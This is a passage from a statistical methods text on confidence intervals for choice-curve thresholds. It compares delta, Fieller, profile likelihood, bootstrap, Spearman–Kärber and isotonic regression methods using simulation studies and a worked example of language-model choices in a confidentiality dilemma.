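| 60% | 40.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| 40% | 60.5% | 94.7% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 83.7% |

Fieller's method maintains its nominal coverage in every row, but only by giving unbounded sets more often as power falls. The delta method gradually loses coverage, and at 99% power and below, almost all of its intervals that missed the true ratio were too low. At 20% power, the penalized method does no better than the delta method, as the Gleser–Hwang theorem would suggest.

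The graded set's slope is 3.5 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a power of about 94%. The delta column is still too pessimistic for this set. Its threshold, measured from the centre of the ladder, is a ratio of zero, and Wang and colleagues found that delta intervals contained the true value too often when the ratio was zero. The table's warning applies more to thresholds near the end of a ladder, such as the second model's $97,000.

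Choice data differ from normal averages, so Wang and colleagues also simulated experiments based on three real dose-response studies. In one, 50 women in labour each received one of five doses of a painkiller. That study was the same size as the graded set and had a steep response curve. The delta method covered the true median dose in 90.8% of simulations, Fieller's method in 97.4% and the penalized method in 97.0%. In a study of beetles and insecticide with a flatter curve, the delta method covered the true value too often, in 98.5% of simulations, compared with 94.9% for Fieller's method and 95.1% for the penalized method. In the third study, which had nine doses and a moderate sample, coverage was 93.9% for the delta method, 95.6% for Fieller's and 95.5% for the penalized method.

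Fieller's set was unbounded in about 14% of the simulations for both the painkiller and the beetles, but probably for opposite reasons. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increased the share to 34% for the beetles, as expected if many of the slopes were only just distinguishable from zero. The share for the painkiller stayed at 14.5%, which suggests that the data were separated, making the slope's standard error so large that the confidence level hardly matters.

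E and colleagues studied a case even closer to the running example. One of their six designs had doses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a log scale, a true threshold of 3 and a slope of 2. For each design, they generated 1,000 data sets at each of three sizes: 6, 10 and 20 animals per dose. In many data sets, at most one dose had both deaths and survivals, so the fitted slope was infinite and neither the delta method nor Fieller's method gave an interval. In the design that resembles the graded set, this happened 183 times with 6 animals per dose, 57 times with 10, and 3 times with 20. E and colleagues counted each of these cases as a miss, so coverage for the two methods could not exceed 81.7% with 6 animals per dose, or 94.3% with 10.

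The graded set's fitted slope is steeper than 2, which makes the problem worse. If its curve were the true one, about 15% of repeated experiments would give an infinite slope with ten draws per level, and about 2% would with 20. When E and colleagues excluded data sets with infinite slopes, as many earlier studies had, Fieller's intervals contained the true threshold too often, while the delta and likelihood intervals sometimes contained it too rarely. Delta intervals were usually the shortest and Fieller's the longest, and the differences shrank as the samples grew.

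They proposed a fiducial interval, based on an idea of the statistician R. A. Fisher. A computer can simulate an answer by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and recording "break" if the number is below P. The fiducial method works backwards from the observed answers. It generates many sets of random numbers for which some logistic curve would have produced exactly those answers, picks one such curve for each set, and records its threshold. The middle 95% of these thresholds form the interval, which is always finite. In the design that resembles the graded set, the interval contained the true value in 173 of the 183 problem cases with 6 animals per dose and in 56 of the 57 with 10.

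Evidence from psychophysics is also fairly reassuring for experiments like the graded set. McKee and colleagues compared yes–no tasks, whose curves run from 0 to 1, with tasks in which an observer who sees nothing still guesses correctly half the time. Thresholds from the guessing tasks were about twice as variable, and their Fieller-type limits were usually infinite with fewer than about 60 trials. In yes–no tasks, simulated thresholds followed a symmetric, nearly normal distribution even with 60 trials. A dilemma with two options has no correct answer for a language model to guess, so the model's choice curve is of the yes–no kind.

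For a ladder with one varied quantity, the profile likelihood is a sensible default. It can give asymmetric or unbounded limits when the data warrant them, and it doesn't rely on the slope's standard error. Park (2024), in *Deriving Confidence Intervals for ED50/LD50 in Generalized Linear Models*, found it sufficient for models with a single explanatory variable, although bootstrap intervals had better coverage when the dose was on a log scale. *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* reports that, in simulated genetic studies of another ratio, the likelihood and Fieller methods both had coverage above 95% in the harder settings, but the likelihood method was closer to 95%. The delta method was generally the worst of the three. It is still useful for a quick calculation when the slope is at least three or four standard errors from zero and the threshold is well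 inside the ladder.

### Lapses and the curve that runs from 0 to 1

All these intervals assume that the fitted curve has the right shape, and a single lapse can distort a curve that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one of the graded set's ten answers at $100,000 had been a lapse, changing the counts to 0, 1, 5, 9 and 9. The slope would fall from 2.40 to 1.79 and the threshold would rise from $1,000 to about $1,260, with a delta interval of $430 to $3,700. A lapse at $10 would lower the threshold by the same factor. If lapses are equally common at both ends of a symmetric ladder, their effects on the threshold tend to cancel, but lapses at either end make the slope too shallow.

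Wichmann and Hill measured this bias by simulation. Their simulated observer performed a visual task in which guessing is correct 50% of the time, and lapsed on 0% to 5% of trials. They tried seven placements of six stimulus levels, with 20 to 160 trials per level, and fitted 2,000 data sets in each condition. When the fitted curve did not allow for lapses, the estimated threshold was off by up to about 8% of the stimulus range and the estimated slope was up to 30% too shallow. The errors were largest for placements that included very easy stimuli.

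More trials shrank the intervals but did not reduce the bias, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95% interval.

Wichmann and Hill reported that letting the lapse rate vary up to 6% made the estimates essentially unbiased. Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed the bias from ignoring lapses, but found that substantial bias remained after freeing the lapse rate. The documentation of quickpsy, a package for fitting such curves, also reports a failed attempt to reproduce the improvement.

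The extra parameter also makes the threshold less certain, because a low ceiling and a shallow slope can produce similar data. In an example from Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a simulated observer with a true threshold of 0 and no lapses completed 600 trials at each of five intensities from −1 to 1. None of these intensities was high enough for the curve to approach its ceiling. The best fit had a threshold of −0.29 and a lapse rate of 6.6%, and curves with lapse rates of 0% and 10% fitted almost equally well. The 3,000 trials barely narrowed the range of lapse rates assumed at the start.

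The interval can also be harder to compute. *An algorithm for computing profile likelihood based pointwise confidence intervals* tested a curve with a floor and a ceiling as well as a midpoint and slope. Its search for the interval's limits worked well with 50 or more subjects per dose, but more often failed to converge with 20.

Palamedes Toolbox recommends placing some trials at an extreme intensity, where almost any wrong answer must be a lapse. In the confidence dilemma, these could be draws at losses of one cent and $1 billion. However, a model that keeps the secret at $1 billion may be following a strict rule about confidentiality rather than lapsing, and reading a few of its answers should help to tell which. The toolbox also suggests fitting several conditions together with one shared lapse rate, for example all the dilemmas put to the same model. Formatting errors are easier to handle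 because a researcher can count them directly and leave them out of the fit.

A curve with a floor or ceiling also has two possible thresholds. The first is where the underlying logistic curve F reaches one half, and the second is where the model chooses each option half the time. They coincide only if lapses go equally often in both directions. As SAS's documentation notes, with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 100%, an overall probability of one half corresponds to F = 0.44. With the graded set's slope, that would put the second threshold at about $810 when the first is $1,000. The second is the indifference point by definition, but the first may better describe how the model weighs the stakes when it doesn't lapse. A researcher who fits lapses should therefore state which threshold the interval describes.

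## Bootstrap intervals for thresholds and slopes

The bootstrap uses simulation instead of the formulas behind the delta and Fieller intervals. A computer simulates the experiment a few thousand times, and the spread of the resulting estimates measures the uncertainty of the original estimate. For the graded set's threshold, the bootstrap gives almost the same interval as the delta method. For its slope, the most common kind of bootstrap interval has no upper limit, because some of the simulated data sets are separated.

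### The algorithm

The parametric bootstrap has five steps:

1. Fit the logistic curve to the real answers.
2. At each stakes level, simulate as many answers as the real experiment had, using the fitted probability of "break" at that level.
3. Fit a new curve to the simulated counts, and record its threshold and slope.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times. Each repetition is a replicate.
5. Sort the 2,000 thresholds. The 50th from the bottom and the 50th from the top are the limits of a 95% interval. Do the same for the slopes.

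For the graded set, the fitted probability at $100 is 0.083. To simulate the ten answers at that level, the computer draws ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and records a "break" for each number below 0.083. If this produces two breaks and the other levels produce 0, 6, 9 and 10, the simulated counts are 0, 2, 6, 9 and 10. The curve fitted to these counts has a threshold of 2.80, or about $630, and a slope of about 2.1. The real data gave a threshold of $1,000 and a slope of 2.40.

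The nonparametric bootstrap changes only step 2. Instead of using the curve, it draws ten answers from the ten observed at that level, putting each one back before drawing the next. One of the ten answers at $100 was "break", so each simulated answer there has a 10% chance of being "break". At $10 the model always kept the secret, so every replicate has a count of 0. In the parametric version, about 8% of replicates have at least one "break" at $10. (With the step set, every level is unanimous, and the nonparametric interval has zero width.)

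Both versions assume that answers at the same level are independent and have the same probability of being "break". The parametric version also assumes that the fitted curve is right. Wichmann and Hill (2001) prefer it because anyone who estimates a threshold from a curve has already made that assumption. They add that two observers who saw the same stimuli and have the same fitted curve should get the same intervals. The nonparametric version can give them different intervals, because it treats the noise in each observer's counts as real.

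### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

Step 5 describes the percentile interval. For the graded set's threshold, it runs from about $400 to $2,500 with either version of the bootstrap.

The basic interval uses the same two quantiles but reflects them around the original estimate:

lower limit = 2 × estimate − upper quantile

upper limit = 2 × estimate − lower quantile.

The basic interval extends further down when replicates often land far above the estimate that generated them, because the estimate itself may then be far above the truth. This makes no difference for the graded set, which is symmetric, but it matters for the second model, which broke the confidence 0, 0, 0, 1 and 5 times and had a threshold of $97,000. For that model, the parametric percentile interval is about $37,000 to $700,000, and the basic interval is about $14,000 to $250,000. The percentile interval is much closer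 to the profile likelihood interval, which is $36,000 to $1.1 million.

BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". A BCa interval also takes its limits from the sorted replicates, but it adjusts which quantiles to use:

adjusted quantile = Φ( w + (w + z) / (1 − a × (w + z)) ).

Here z is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a normal score into a probability. If w and a are both zero, the formula returns the usual 2.5% and 97.5%. The term w corrects for bias, the tendency of replicates to fall on one side of the estimate that generated them. The term a, the acceleration, corrects for skewness, which arises when the standard error changes with the true value. Hill (2001), in *Testing Hypotheses About Psychometric Functions*, computes w as the normal score of the share of replicates at or below the original estimate, and a from the skewness of the log-likelihood's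 derivative across replicates.

The BCa bias correction can be wrong in small experiments because many replicates may tie with the estimate. The graded set is symmetric, so its BCa interval should match its percentile interval. But only a limited number of different counts can occur, so about 31% of the parametric replicates have a threshold of exactly $1,000, the same as the estimate. If all of these ties count as "at or below" the estimate, the share of replicates in that group is 65% instead of 50%, and the BCa interval moves to about $630 to $4,000. Counting half of the ties avoids this.

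### Foster and Bischof's comparison with probit formulas

Probit analysis is the traditional way to fit such curves in toxicology and psychophysics. It uses a cumulative normal curve, and its formula for the threshold's standard error corresponds to the delta method. Foster and Bischof (1991), in *Thresholds From Psychometric Functions*, compared this formula with a parametric bootstrap in twelve simulated designs, with three, five or nine levels and 5, 10 or 100 trials per level. For each design, they generated 1,000 data sets, used 100 bootstrap replicates per data set, and measured how far the average estimated standard error was from the true one.

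Three of the designs had five levels, one unit apart and centred on the threshold, like the graded set's ladder. These are the percentage errors:

| Trials per level | Threshold: bootstrap | Threshold: formula | Slope: bootstrap | Slope: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −7.4% | −5.3% | −6.4% | +21.6% |
| 10 | −7.2% | −5.7% | −1.5% | −4.7% |
| 100 | −4.7% | −1.4% | −2.3% | −1.5% |

For thresholds, the formula was closer to the truth on average than the bootstrap in eleven of the twelve designs, although the paper's subtitle refers to the "superiority" of the bootstrap. The formula's large errors were all for slopes. Its largest error over all twelve designs was 32.0%, compared with 9.9% for the bootstrap.

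The exception was the smallest experiment, with 15 trials in total. In that design, the formula's estimates of the threshold's standard error also had 6.8 times the variance of the bootstrap's across data sets. With about 90 trials or more, the methods performed about equally well. Foster and Bischof suggest considering the bootstrap when an experiment has somewhat fewer than 100 trials in total. They note that confidence intervals need about ten times as many replicates as standard errors do.

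### Wichmann and Hill on the wrong curve

Nobody knows the true shape of a choice curve, so an interval that depended heavily on using a logistic function would be hard to trust. Wichmann and Hill simulated an observer whose true curve was the average of four common S-shaped curves, including the logistic, and fitted each of the four to the data. They used the same seven placements and numbers of trials as in their lapse simulations, and calculated how much of the variation in BCa interval width came from the choice of curve.

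The choice of curve accounted for 0.13% of the variation in the threshold at the curve's midpoint and 0.92% of the variation in the slope there. It accounted for 11.4% in the stimulus at which the underlying curve reaches 20%, more than the placement of the levels did. An indifference point is at the midpoint, where the choice of curve matters least, but a researcher who wanted the loss at which a model reveals a secret 20% of the time would need to try several curves. These simulations measured the width of the intervals, not their coverage, and the four curves were almost indistinguishable.

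The bootstrap also assumes that estimates scatter around the fitted curve the same way they would around the true one. To test this, Wichmann and Hill repeat the bootstrap from eight nearby combinations of threshold and slope and report the widest interval. In their simulations, the widest threshold interval was seldom more than about 1.5 times as wide as the original for five of the seven placements. For the other two, which had no level near the top of the curve, it could be more than three times as wide in small experiments.

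Wichmann and Hill recommended BCa intervals mainly because of theoretical work and results from other fields. Hill's thesis then tested the intervals' coverage for psychometric functions.

### Hill's coverage tests

Hill simulated 500 experiments for each combination of seven placements and four sample sizes, from 120 to 960 trials, and used 1,999 parametric replicates per experiment. The intervals' nominal coverage was 95.4%, equivalent to two standard errors on either side.

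The simplest case was a yes–no task with a logistic curve and no lapses, which also best matches the confidence dilemma. BCa intervals for the threshold had an average coverage of 95.2%, and percentile intervals did equally well. The basic interval was less consistent across placements. For slopes, BCa intervals were among the best. Percentile intervals contained the true slope about as often as they should, but they tended to be too high, so most of those that missed the true slope were entirely above it.

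Lapses made every method worse. The coverage of BCa intervals for the threshold fell to 88.4% on average when the true curve had a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 99% and the fit had to estimate both. Percentile intervals stayed closer to the target. For slopes, coverage mostly fell below the target, and in many designs every percentile interval that missed the true slope lay entirely above it. Hill attributed part of the problem to the difficulty of estimating the lapse rate.

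### Where the bootstrap was no better

In the yes–no task without lapses, Hill found that no bootstrap method did better than the formulas from probit analysis, which for thresholds amount to Fieller's method. Hill therefore recommends the formulas here, since they need far less computing. The smallest experiments had 120 trials, and Hill cautions that the result probably doesn't extend to very small ones.

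Studies of other problems have found the bootstrap worse than the alternatives. In the simulations of *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018), it had poorer coverage than the classic interval based on a standard error, and the report recommends it only when other methods can't be used. *SLOE* (2021) found that percentile intervals lacked proper coverage in logistic regressions with many variables, although a choice curve has only two parameters.

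The profile likelihood therefore remains the default for a single ladder's threshold, and the bootstrap is more useful when the analysis includes steps that have no ready formula.

### Why slope intervals are skewed

Wichmann and Hill found that slope estimates were skewed and biased with fewer than 480 trials, even with the best of their placements. The graded set shows why, since only two of its answers are exceptions to a sharp switch at $1,000 (one "break" at $100 and one "keep" at $10,000). The fitted slope depends mainly on the number of exceptions, and a replicate can easily have one or two more or fewer. For each number of exceptions, the table gives an example and the share of parametric replicates with that number. An exception at $10 or $100,000 counts as two, because it flattens the curve about as much as two exceptions nearer $1,000.

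| Exceptions | Example of counts | Slope | Share of replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | infinite | 15% |
| 1 | 0, 0, 6, 9, 10 | 3.0 | 27% |
| 2 | 0, 1, 5, 9, 10 | 2.4 | 26% |
| 3 | 0, 2, 4, 9, 10 | 2.0 | 17% |
| 4 | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 5 or more | 0, 3, 5, 8, 10 | 1.6 or less | 6% |

In these examples, adding two exceptions lowers the slope by 0.6, but removing two makes it infinite. With no exceptions, the answers are mixed only at $1,000, so a steeper curve always fits better, and the best fit is a vertical line at $1,000.

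These replicates cause few problems for the threshold, which is $1,000 in nearly all of them. But about 300 of the 2,000 slopes are infinite, and the upper limit of a percentile interval is the 50th slope from the top, so the interval runs from about 1.6 to infinity. The nonparametric version has the same problem, because about 12% of its slopes are infinite.

The profile likelihood interval for the same data, 1.35 to 4.15, is more informative because it takes into account the two exceptions in the real answers, which would be very unlikely if the slope were, say, 10. The percentile interval only shows which slopes a researcher might estimate if the true slope were 2.40, and infinite estimates would then be fairly common.

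### What to do with infinite slopes

A researcher may not notice these replicates, because the software usually reports a finite estimate. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) describes such estimates and their standard errors as "mere artefacts" of the fitting procedure. The usual sign is a large coefficient with a very large standard error, such as the coefficient of 15.98 with a standard error of 602.91 in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026). In a bootstrap, it's safer to check each replicate's counts for separation than to look for large slopes.

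One option is to drop the replicates with infinite slopes. Foster and Bischof excluded data sets whose estimated threshold or slope was more than 20 times the stimulus range, and *SLOE* discarded separated replicates before taking a median. For the graded set, dropping the infinite slopes gives an interval of about 1.6 to 3.4. The upper limit is below the profile likelihood interval's, and even below the Wald interval's 3.7, because dropping removes only the steepest replicates. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) discusses the same practice for ratios of probabilities, which are infinite when the denominator is zero, and finds no clear justification for it.

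**Capping** replaces every infinite slope with a large number. For the graded set, 15% of the replicates are at the cap, including the 50th from the top, which sets the upper limit. The upper limit therefore equals whatever cap is chosen, whether 10 or 50. Capping is harmless when fewer than 2.5% of the slopes reach the cap. Foster and Bischof used a mild form of capping, moving the two most extreme replicate values at each end inward. Wichmann and Hill restricted the slope parameter to values between 0 and 15 during fitting, which has a similar effect. They argue that the experimental context often justifies such limits, but a researcher may have little idea how steep a language model's choice curve can be.

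**Penalizing the fit.** A penalized fit lowers the log-likelihood of very steep curves so that the best slope is always finite. The statistician David Firth proposed a widely used penalty in 1993, which multiplies the likelihood by a term based on how much information the data carry about the two parameters. That term falls to zero as the curve becomes vertical, because the weights n × P × (1 − P) vanish at levels away from the threshold. With this penalty, the replicate with counts of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 has a slope of about 3.5. The penalty also lowers the slope of the graded set from 2.40 to about 2.1, so the researcher must use it for the original fit as well as every replicate.

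*Empirical bias-reducing adjustments to estimating functions* (2020) notes that Firth's method, unlike most other bias corrections, does not start from the ordinary estimate, so it still works when that estimate is infinite. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) compared Firth's method with ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients directly. The ridge estimates were slightly more accurate than Firth's when a bootstrap was used to choose the strength of the penalty, but this took much more computing. The paper's intervals, which combined penalized likelihood profiles from many bootstrap samples, had satisfactory coverage even for the variable that caused the separation.

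Penalizing is the best of these options if a study needs finite slopes. Otherwise, the researcher can leave the infinite values in the sorted list and report that the bootstrap interval has no upper limit.

### What the bootstrap can't reproduce

A bootstrap reproduces only the variation among the units it resamples. Wichmann and Hill warn that it does not measure the variability of the underlying threshold, because repeating a simulation is no substitute for repeating the measurement. For the graded set, every replicate is based on the same prompt, so adding replicates does not capture differences between wordings. To include those differences, the researcher would have to resample whole wordings.

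Two recent studies of language models state what their bootstrap intervals cover. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) resampled whole "LLM-participants", keeping each one's answers together, and refitted its models 2,000 times. Its intervals reflect stimulus sampling, trial order and decoding randomness for one configuration of a model, but not differences between models or versions. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) resampled questions along with all their answers, so its intervals reflect the choice of questions but not the variation from running the same questions again.

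The simulation should also follow the design of the experiment. In the earlier example of position bias, the answer at $1,000 depended entirely on which option came first. Resampling all ten answers together gives counts from 0 to 10, while resampling within each order gives a count of exactly five every time, as repeating the experiment would.

The same applies when a researcher chooses later stakes levels after seeing the first answers. In simulations of such experiments, Hill found that bootstrap intervals could have too little coverage if the replicates treated the levels as fixed in advance. Each replicate should choose its levels by the rule the researcher used.

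## Estimates that assume no particular curve: Spearman–Kärber and its relatives

The delta, Fieller and profile likelihood intervals and the parametric bootstrap all assume that the choice curve is logistic. The curve may not follow that shape when a model reasons before it answers. Other methods need only the share of "break" answers at each stakes level. The best known is the Spearman–Kärber estimator, which Charles Spearman published in 1908 and G. Kärber in 1931. For the graded set it gives $1,000, with an interval of about $370 to $2,700. When the choice curve is lopsided, however, it estimates something other than the indifference point.

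### The estimator and its variance

Suppose each draw has a hidden switching point, so that the model would break the confidence if the loss were above that point and keep it if the loss were below. Switching points vary from draw to draw, and the choice curve at x is the share of them that lie below x. The rise in the curve between two neighbouring levels is therefore the share of switching points that lie between them.

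The Spearman–Kärber method places each of these shares at the midpoint of its gap and takes the mean. The graded set's shares are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, so the rises are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the mean on the log scale is

0.1 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 3.0,

which is $1,000. When the gaps are equal, there is a shortcut:

mean = top level + half a gap − gap × (sum of the shares) = 5.5 − 2.5 = 3.0.

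The shortcut shows that the estimate depends only on the total number of "break" answers. With ten draws per level, an extra "break" at any level lowers the estimate by 0.1.

It also leads directly to the variance. The shares at different levels are independent, so their variances add up:

Var(mean) = gap² × sum of p × (1 − p) / (n − 1).

Here p is the observed share at a level and n is the number of draws there. For the graded set this is (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09) / 9 = 0.048, and the standard error is 0.219. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 2.57 to 3.43, or about $370 to $2,700. (If every level is unanimous, every term is zero and so is the estimated variance.)

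Some software divides by n instead of n − 1. An example in brsr's R package *tsk* has doses of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with 20 animals at each dose, and 0, 3, 17 and 20 animals responding. The package reports a median dose of 31.6 and an interval of 19.0 to 52.6, which matches division by n. Dividing by n − 1 would give 18.7 to 53.3. The difference is larger with ten draws, where dividing by n would narrow the graded set's interval to about $390 to $2,550. Dividing by n − 1 is better because p × (1 − p) / n is on average slightly smaller than the true variance of a share.

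The delta method's standard error for the same data was 0.204, so not assuming a logistic curve adds almost nothing to the standard error here. If the true curve is logistic and an evenly spaced ladder covers the whole rise, the variance of either estimate is close to gap / (n × slope). For the graded set that is 1 / (10 × 2.4), which gives a standard error of 0.204.

### A mean is not a 50% point

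The Spearman–Kärber estimate is the mean of the switching points, whereas the indifference point is their median, the value that half of them lie below. The two are equal when the curve is symmetric, as in the graded set, but can differ a lot when it isn't.

Suppose that a model breaks the confidence 0, 6, 7, 8 and 10 times out of ten on the usual ladder. It often gives up the secret for a modest sum, but on some draws it holds out until the loss is very large. The mean is

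0.6 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.4,

or about $250. But the share of "break" answers is already 60% at $100, and a straight line between $10 and $100 crosses one half at about $68. At $250, the same kind of interpolation puts the probability of breaking the confidence at 64%, so the model is not indifferent there. The interval around the mean runs from about $78 to $810 and leaves out $68 altogether.

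The logistic fit has nearly the same error, with a threshold of about $230 for these counts. This is because a logistic curve is symmetric and its maximum-likelihood fit must reproduce the total number of "break" answers, which also determines the Spearman–Kärber mean. A standard goodness-of-fit test wouldn't reject the logistic curve with so few draws. Agreement between the two methods is therefore poor evidence that either has found the 50% point. Comparing them with the interpolated crossing is more informative, but the crossing's bootstrap interval for these data runs from about $40 to $1,000, so 50 answers are too few to establish that the curve is lopsided.

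A mean also depends on the scale. A mean taken on a log scale converts to the geometric mean in dollars, which is $1,000 for the graded set's switching points. In plain dollars, the midpoints of the four gaps are $55, $550, $5,500 and $55,000, and the mean switching point is about $7,900. The true 50% point is the same loss on either scale. Anyone who reports a Spearman–Kärber estimate as an exchange rate should therefore name the scale and say that the figure is a mean.

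### What the ladder has to cover

The rises add up to 1 only if the shares start at 0 and end at 1. If one of the graded set's answers at $100,000 had been "keep", 10% of the switching points would lie somewhere above the ladder, and the researcher would have to assume where. If the researcher assumes that the model always breaks the confidence at $1 million, the missing 10% goes halfway between $100,000 and $1 million, and the estimate is $1,260. If the researcher assumes $1 billion instead, the estimate is about $1,780.

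In 2001 the psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich suggested a rule of thumb for avoiding this problem: the true probability should be at most 2% at the lowest level and at least 98% at the highest. Small departures from this rule have little effect on the estimated mean. In their simulations with five levels and a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, moving the lowest level from the curve's 1% point to its 8% point raised the average estimate only from 0.500 to 0.502.

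A stakes level of exactly zero causes a different problem, because zero has no logarithm. Bayer's *TSK method*, a documentation page for toxicology software, lists unsafe handling of log10(0) among the bugs fixed from an older implementation. It adds that regulatory ecotoxicology still sometimes uses the Spearman–Kärber method, although interpolation from a smooth line is more common.

The shares should also never fall as the stakes rise. The true curve may always increase, but with ten draws per level the observed shares will sometimes be out of order. Suppose that the counts are 0, 5, 3, 9 and 10. The usual repair is to pool adjacent violators, working up from the bottom of the ladder:

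1. Find the first level whose share is higher than the next level's share.
2. Replace both shares with their combined share, counting each draw equally.
3. If the combined share is now out of order with a neighbour, pool that level too.
4. Continue until no share is lower than the one before it.

Here the method pools the levels at $100 and $1,000, which together have 8 "break" answers out of 20, so both shares become 0.4. The resulting shares are 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 1. They make the observed answers more probable than any other sequence that never decreases.

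With equal gaps and equal numbers of draws, pooling doesn't change the total, so the mean stays at 2.8, or about $630. Pooling does affect the estimated 50% point. Before pooling, the share equals one half at $100, falls below it, and crosses it again between $1,000 and $10,000. After pooling, there is only one crossing.

### The trimmed version

Hamilton, Russo and Thurston published a trimmed version of the Spearman–Kärber method for toxicity tests in 1977. It ignores the lowest and highest parts of the curve, such as everything below 20% and above 80%, and takes the mean of the switching points in between. With those cutoffs, the shares need to reach only 20% and 80% within the ladder, so a single lapse at the top no longer forces the researcher to invent another level.

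Trimming also reduces the influence of a long tail. For the lopsided counts of 0, 6, 7, 8 and 10, the interpolated curve reaches 20% at x = 1.33 and 80% at x = 4. The middle 60% of the switching points consists of 40% between 1.33 and 2, 10% between 2 and 3, and 10% between 3 and 4. Their mean is

(0.4 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 3.5) / 0.6 = 2.11,

or about $130. That is roughly halfway, on the log scale, between the untrimmed $250 and the interpolated crossing at $68. As the trim approaches 50% on each side, the estimate approaches the crossing itself.

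Trimming makes the result depend on how much the researcher chooses to trim. When the curve is lopsided, the trimmed mean is neither the full mean nor the median, and each choice of trim gives a slightly different target. Heavy trimming also discards information, because the estimate then relies on the few levels nearest the crossing. Software that picks the smallest workable trim for each data set makes models harder to compare, because it may trim one model's data by 0% and another's by 20%. Fixing the same trim for every model in advance avoids this problem.

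### Miller and Ulrich's simulations

Miller and Ulrich tested the untrimmed method against probit analysis, which fits a cumulative normal curve. Their simulated experiments had 5, 11 or 21 evenly spaced levels, from the 1% to the 99% point of the true curve, and between about 30 and 1,000 trials in total. They used 20 true curves, 11 of them skewed, and simulated 30,000 experiments for each combination. Before each probit fit, they ran a goodness-of-fit test and excluded any data set that clearly did not fit a normal curve, since an alert researcher would do the same.

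They compared four estimates of location: the mean and the median from each method. The two probit estimates are the same number, because a normal curve is symmetric. The Spearman–Kärber median is the interpolated 50% crossing. These are averages over the 20 curves for experiments with five levels, and the coverage columns refer to bootstrap intervals with a nominal level of 95%:

| Total trials | Standard error: probit | Standard error: Spearman–Kärber mean | Standard error: interpolated crossing | Coverage of the true 50% point: probit | Coverage of the true 50% point: interpolated crossing |
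|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.277 | 89.1% | 86.6% |
| 60 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.209 | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.169 | 86.7% | 85.5% |
| 300 | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.104 | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 65.1% | 87.6% |

Miller and Ulrich concluded that the Spearman–Kärber mean was the best measure of location. It was usually the least biased. With five levels and 60 trials, its average absolute bias was 0.012, compared with 0.023 for probit's estimate of the mean. Its advantage in standard error was small and was clearest in small experiments with many levels (0.194 against 0.211 for 30 trials spread over 11 levels). With 1,000 trials, probit's standard error was slightly lower.

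They judged power by dividing the difference between two conditions by its standard error. A bias that is the same in both conditions cancels out, so the estimate with the smallest standard error is best at detecting a difference, such as a change in one model after training. In most designs, this was again the Spearman–Kärber mean.

The method sometimes had a smaller standard error than probit even when the true curve was normal. Miller and Ulrich attributed this mainly to the method's assumption that the curve reaches 0 and 1 at the ends of the ladder. When they moved the outermost levels further out, the advantage shrank or reversed.

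For indifference points, the last two columns matter more than the comparison between the means. Probit's coverage of the true 50% point fell from 89% to 65% as the experiments grew, because its intervals narrowed around an estimate that skewed curves bias towards the mean. A logistic fit has the same weakness. With 60 trials, the interpolated crossing had a standard error about 40% larger than probit's, but its coverage didn't fall sharply. Coverage was about 92% to 93% with 11 or 21 levels and at least 300 trials. With five levels it was between 85% and 90%, partly because a straight line across a wide gap can put the crossing in the wrong place.

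The method can also estimate the spread of the switching points, which corresponds to the slope of a fitted curve. For the graded set, their standard deviation is 0.86 on the log scale, while the fitted logistic curve implies 0.76. Most of that difference comes from the wide gaps between levels. In the simulations with a normal curve and 300 trials, the true standard deviation was 0.250, and the estimates averaged 0.274 with five levels and 0.248 with 11. More draws don't remove this bias. With five levels and 1,000 trials, bootstrap intervals for the standard deviation contained the true value only 64% of the time.

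The vision scientist Stanley Klein, who wrote a commentary on the simulations, suggested to Miller and Ulrich that tasks with a 50% guessing rate might need a weighted version of the method. Answers near the guessing level are mostly noise, but an unweighted sum counts them as much as any others. The confidence dilemma has no guessing rate, so an unweighted sum is adequate for it.

### Isotonic regression

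Isotonic regression estimates the choice curve only by pooling adjacent violators, which are neighboring levels whose choice shares are out of order. It does not estimate the curve between the levels, so researchers usually join the pooled shares with straight lines and find where the line crosses one half. That crossing estimates the indifference point directly, whether or not the curve is symmetric.

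Pooling leaves flat stretches, which can distort the crossing. With pooled shares of 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 1, the line stays at 0.4 from $100 to $1,000 and crosses one half at about $1,600. If the pooled share had been exactly 0.5, every loss from $100 to $1,000 would have counted as a crossing. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) replaces each flat stretch with a single point at the average of the pooled levels. In the example, that point is at x = 2.5 with a share of 0.4, and the line from it to 0.9 at $10,000 crosses one half at about $630. When the shares are already in order, the centred version gives the same result as the ordinary one.

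Oron and Flournoy simulated experiments with five levels and 20, 40 or 80 answers in total. For logistic curves and 40 answers, centring reduced the typical error at the 50% point from 0.56 to 0.47. The improvement was larger for skewed Weibull curves, from 0.59 to 0.42. For staircase curves, which rise, level off and rise again, the centred version was no better with 40 answers and worse with 80.

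They also proposed two ways of getting an interval. Both start from a confidence interval for the share at each level:

- The "global" interval joins the upper limits with straight lines and does the same for the lower limits, which makes a band around the curve. It contains every value of x at which one half lies inside the band.
- The "local" interval takes the width of the band at the crossing and divides it by the slope of the curve there.

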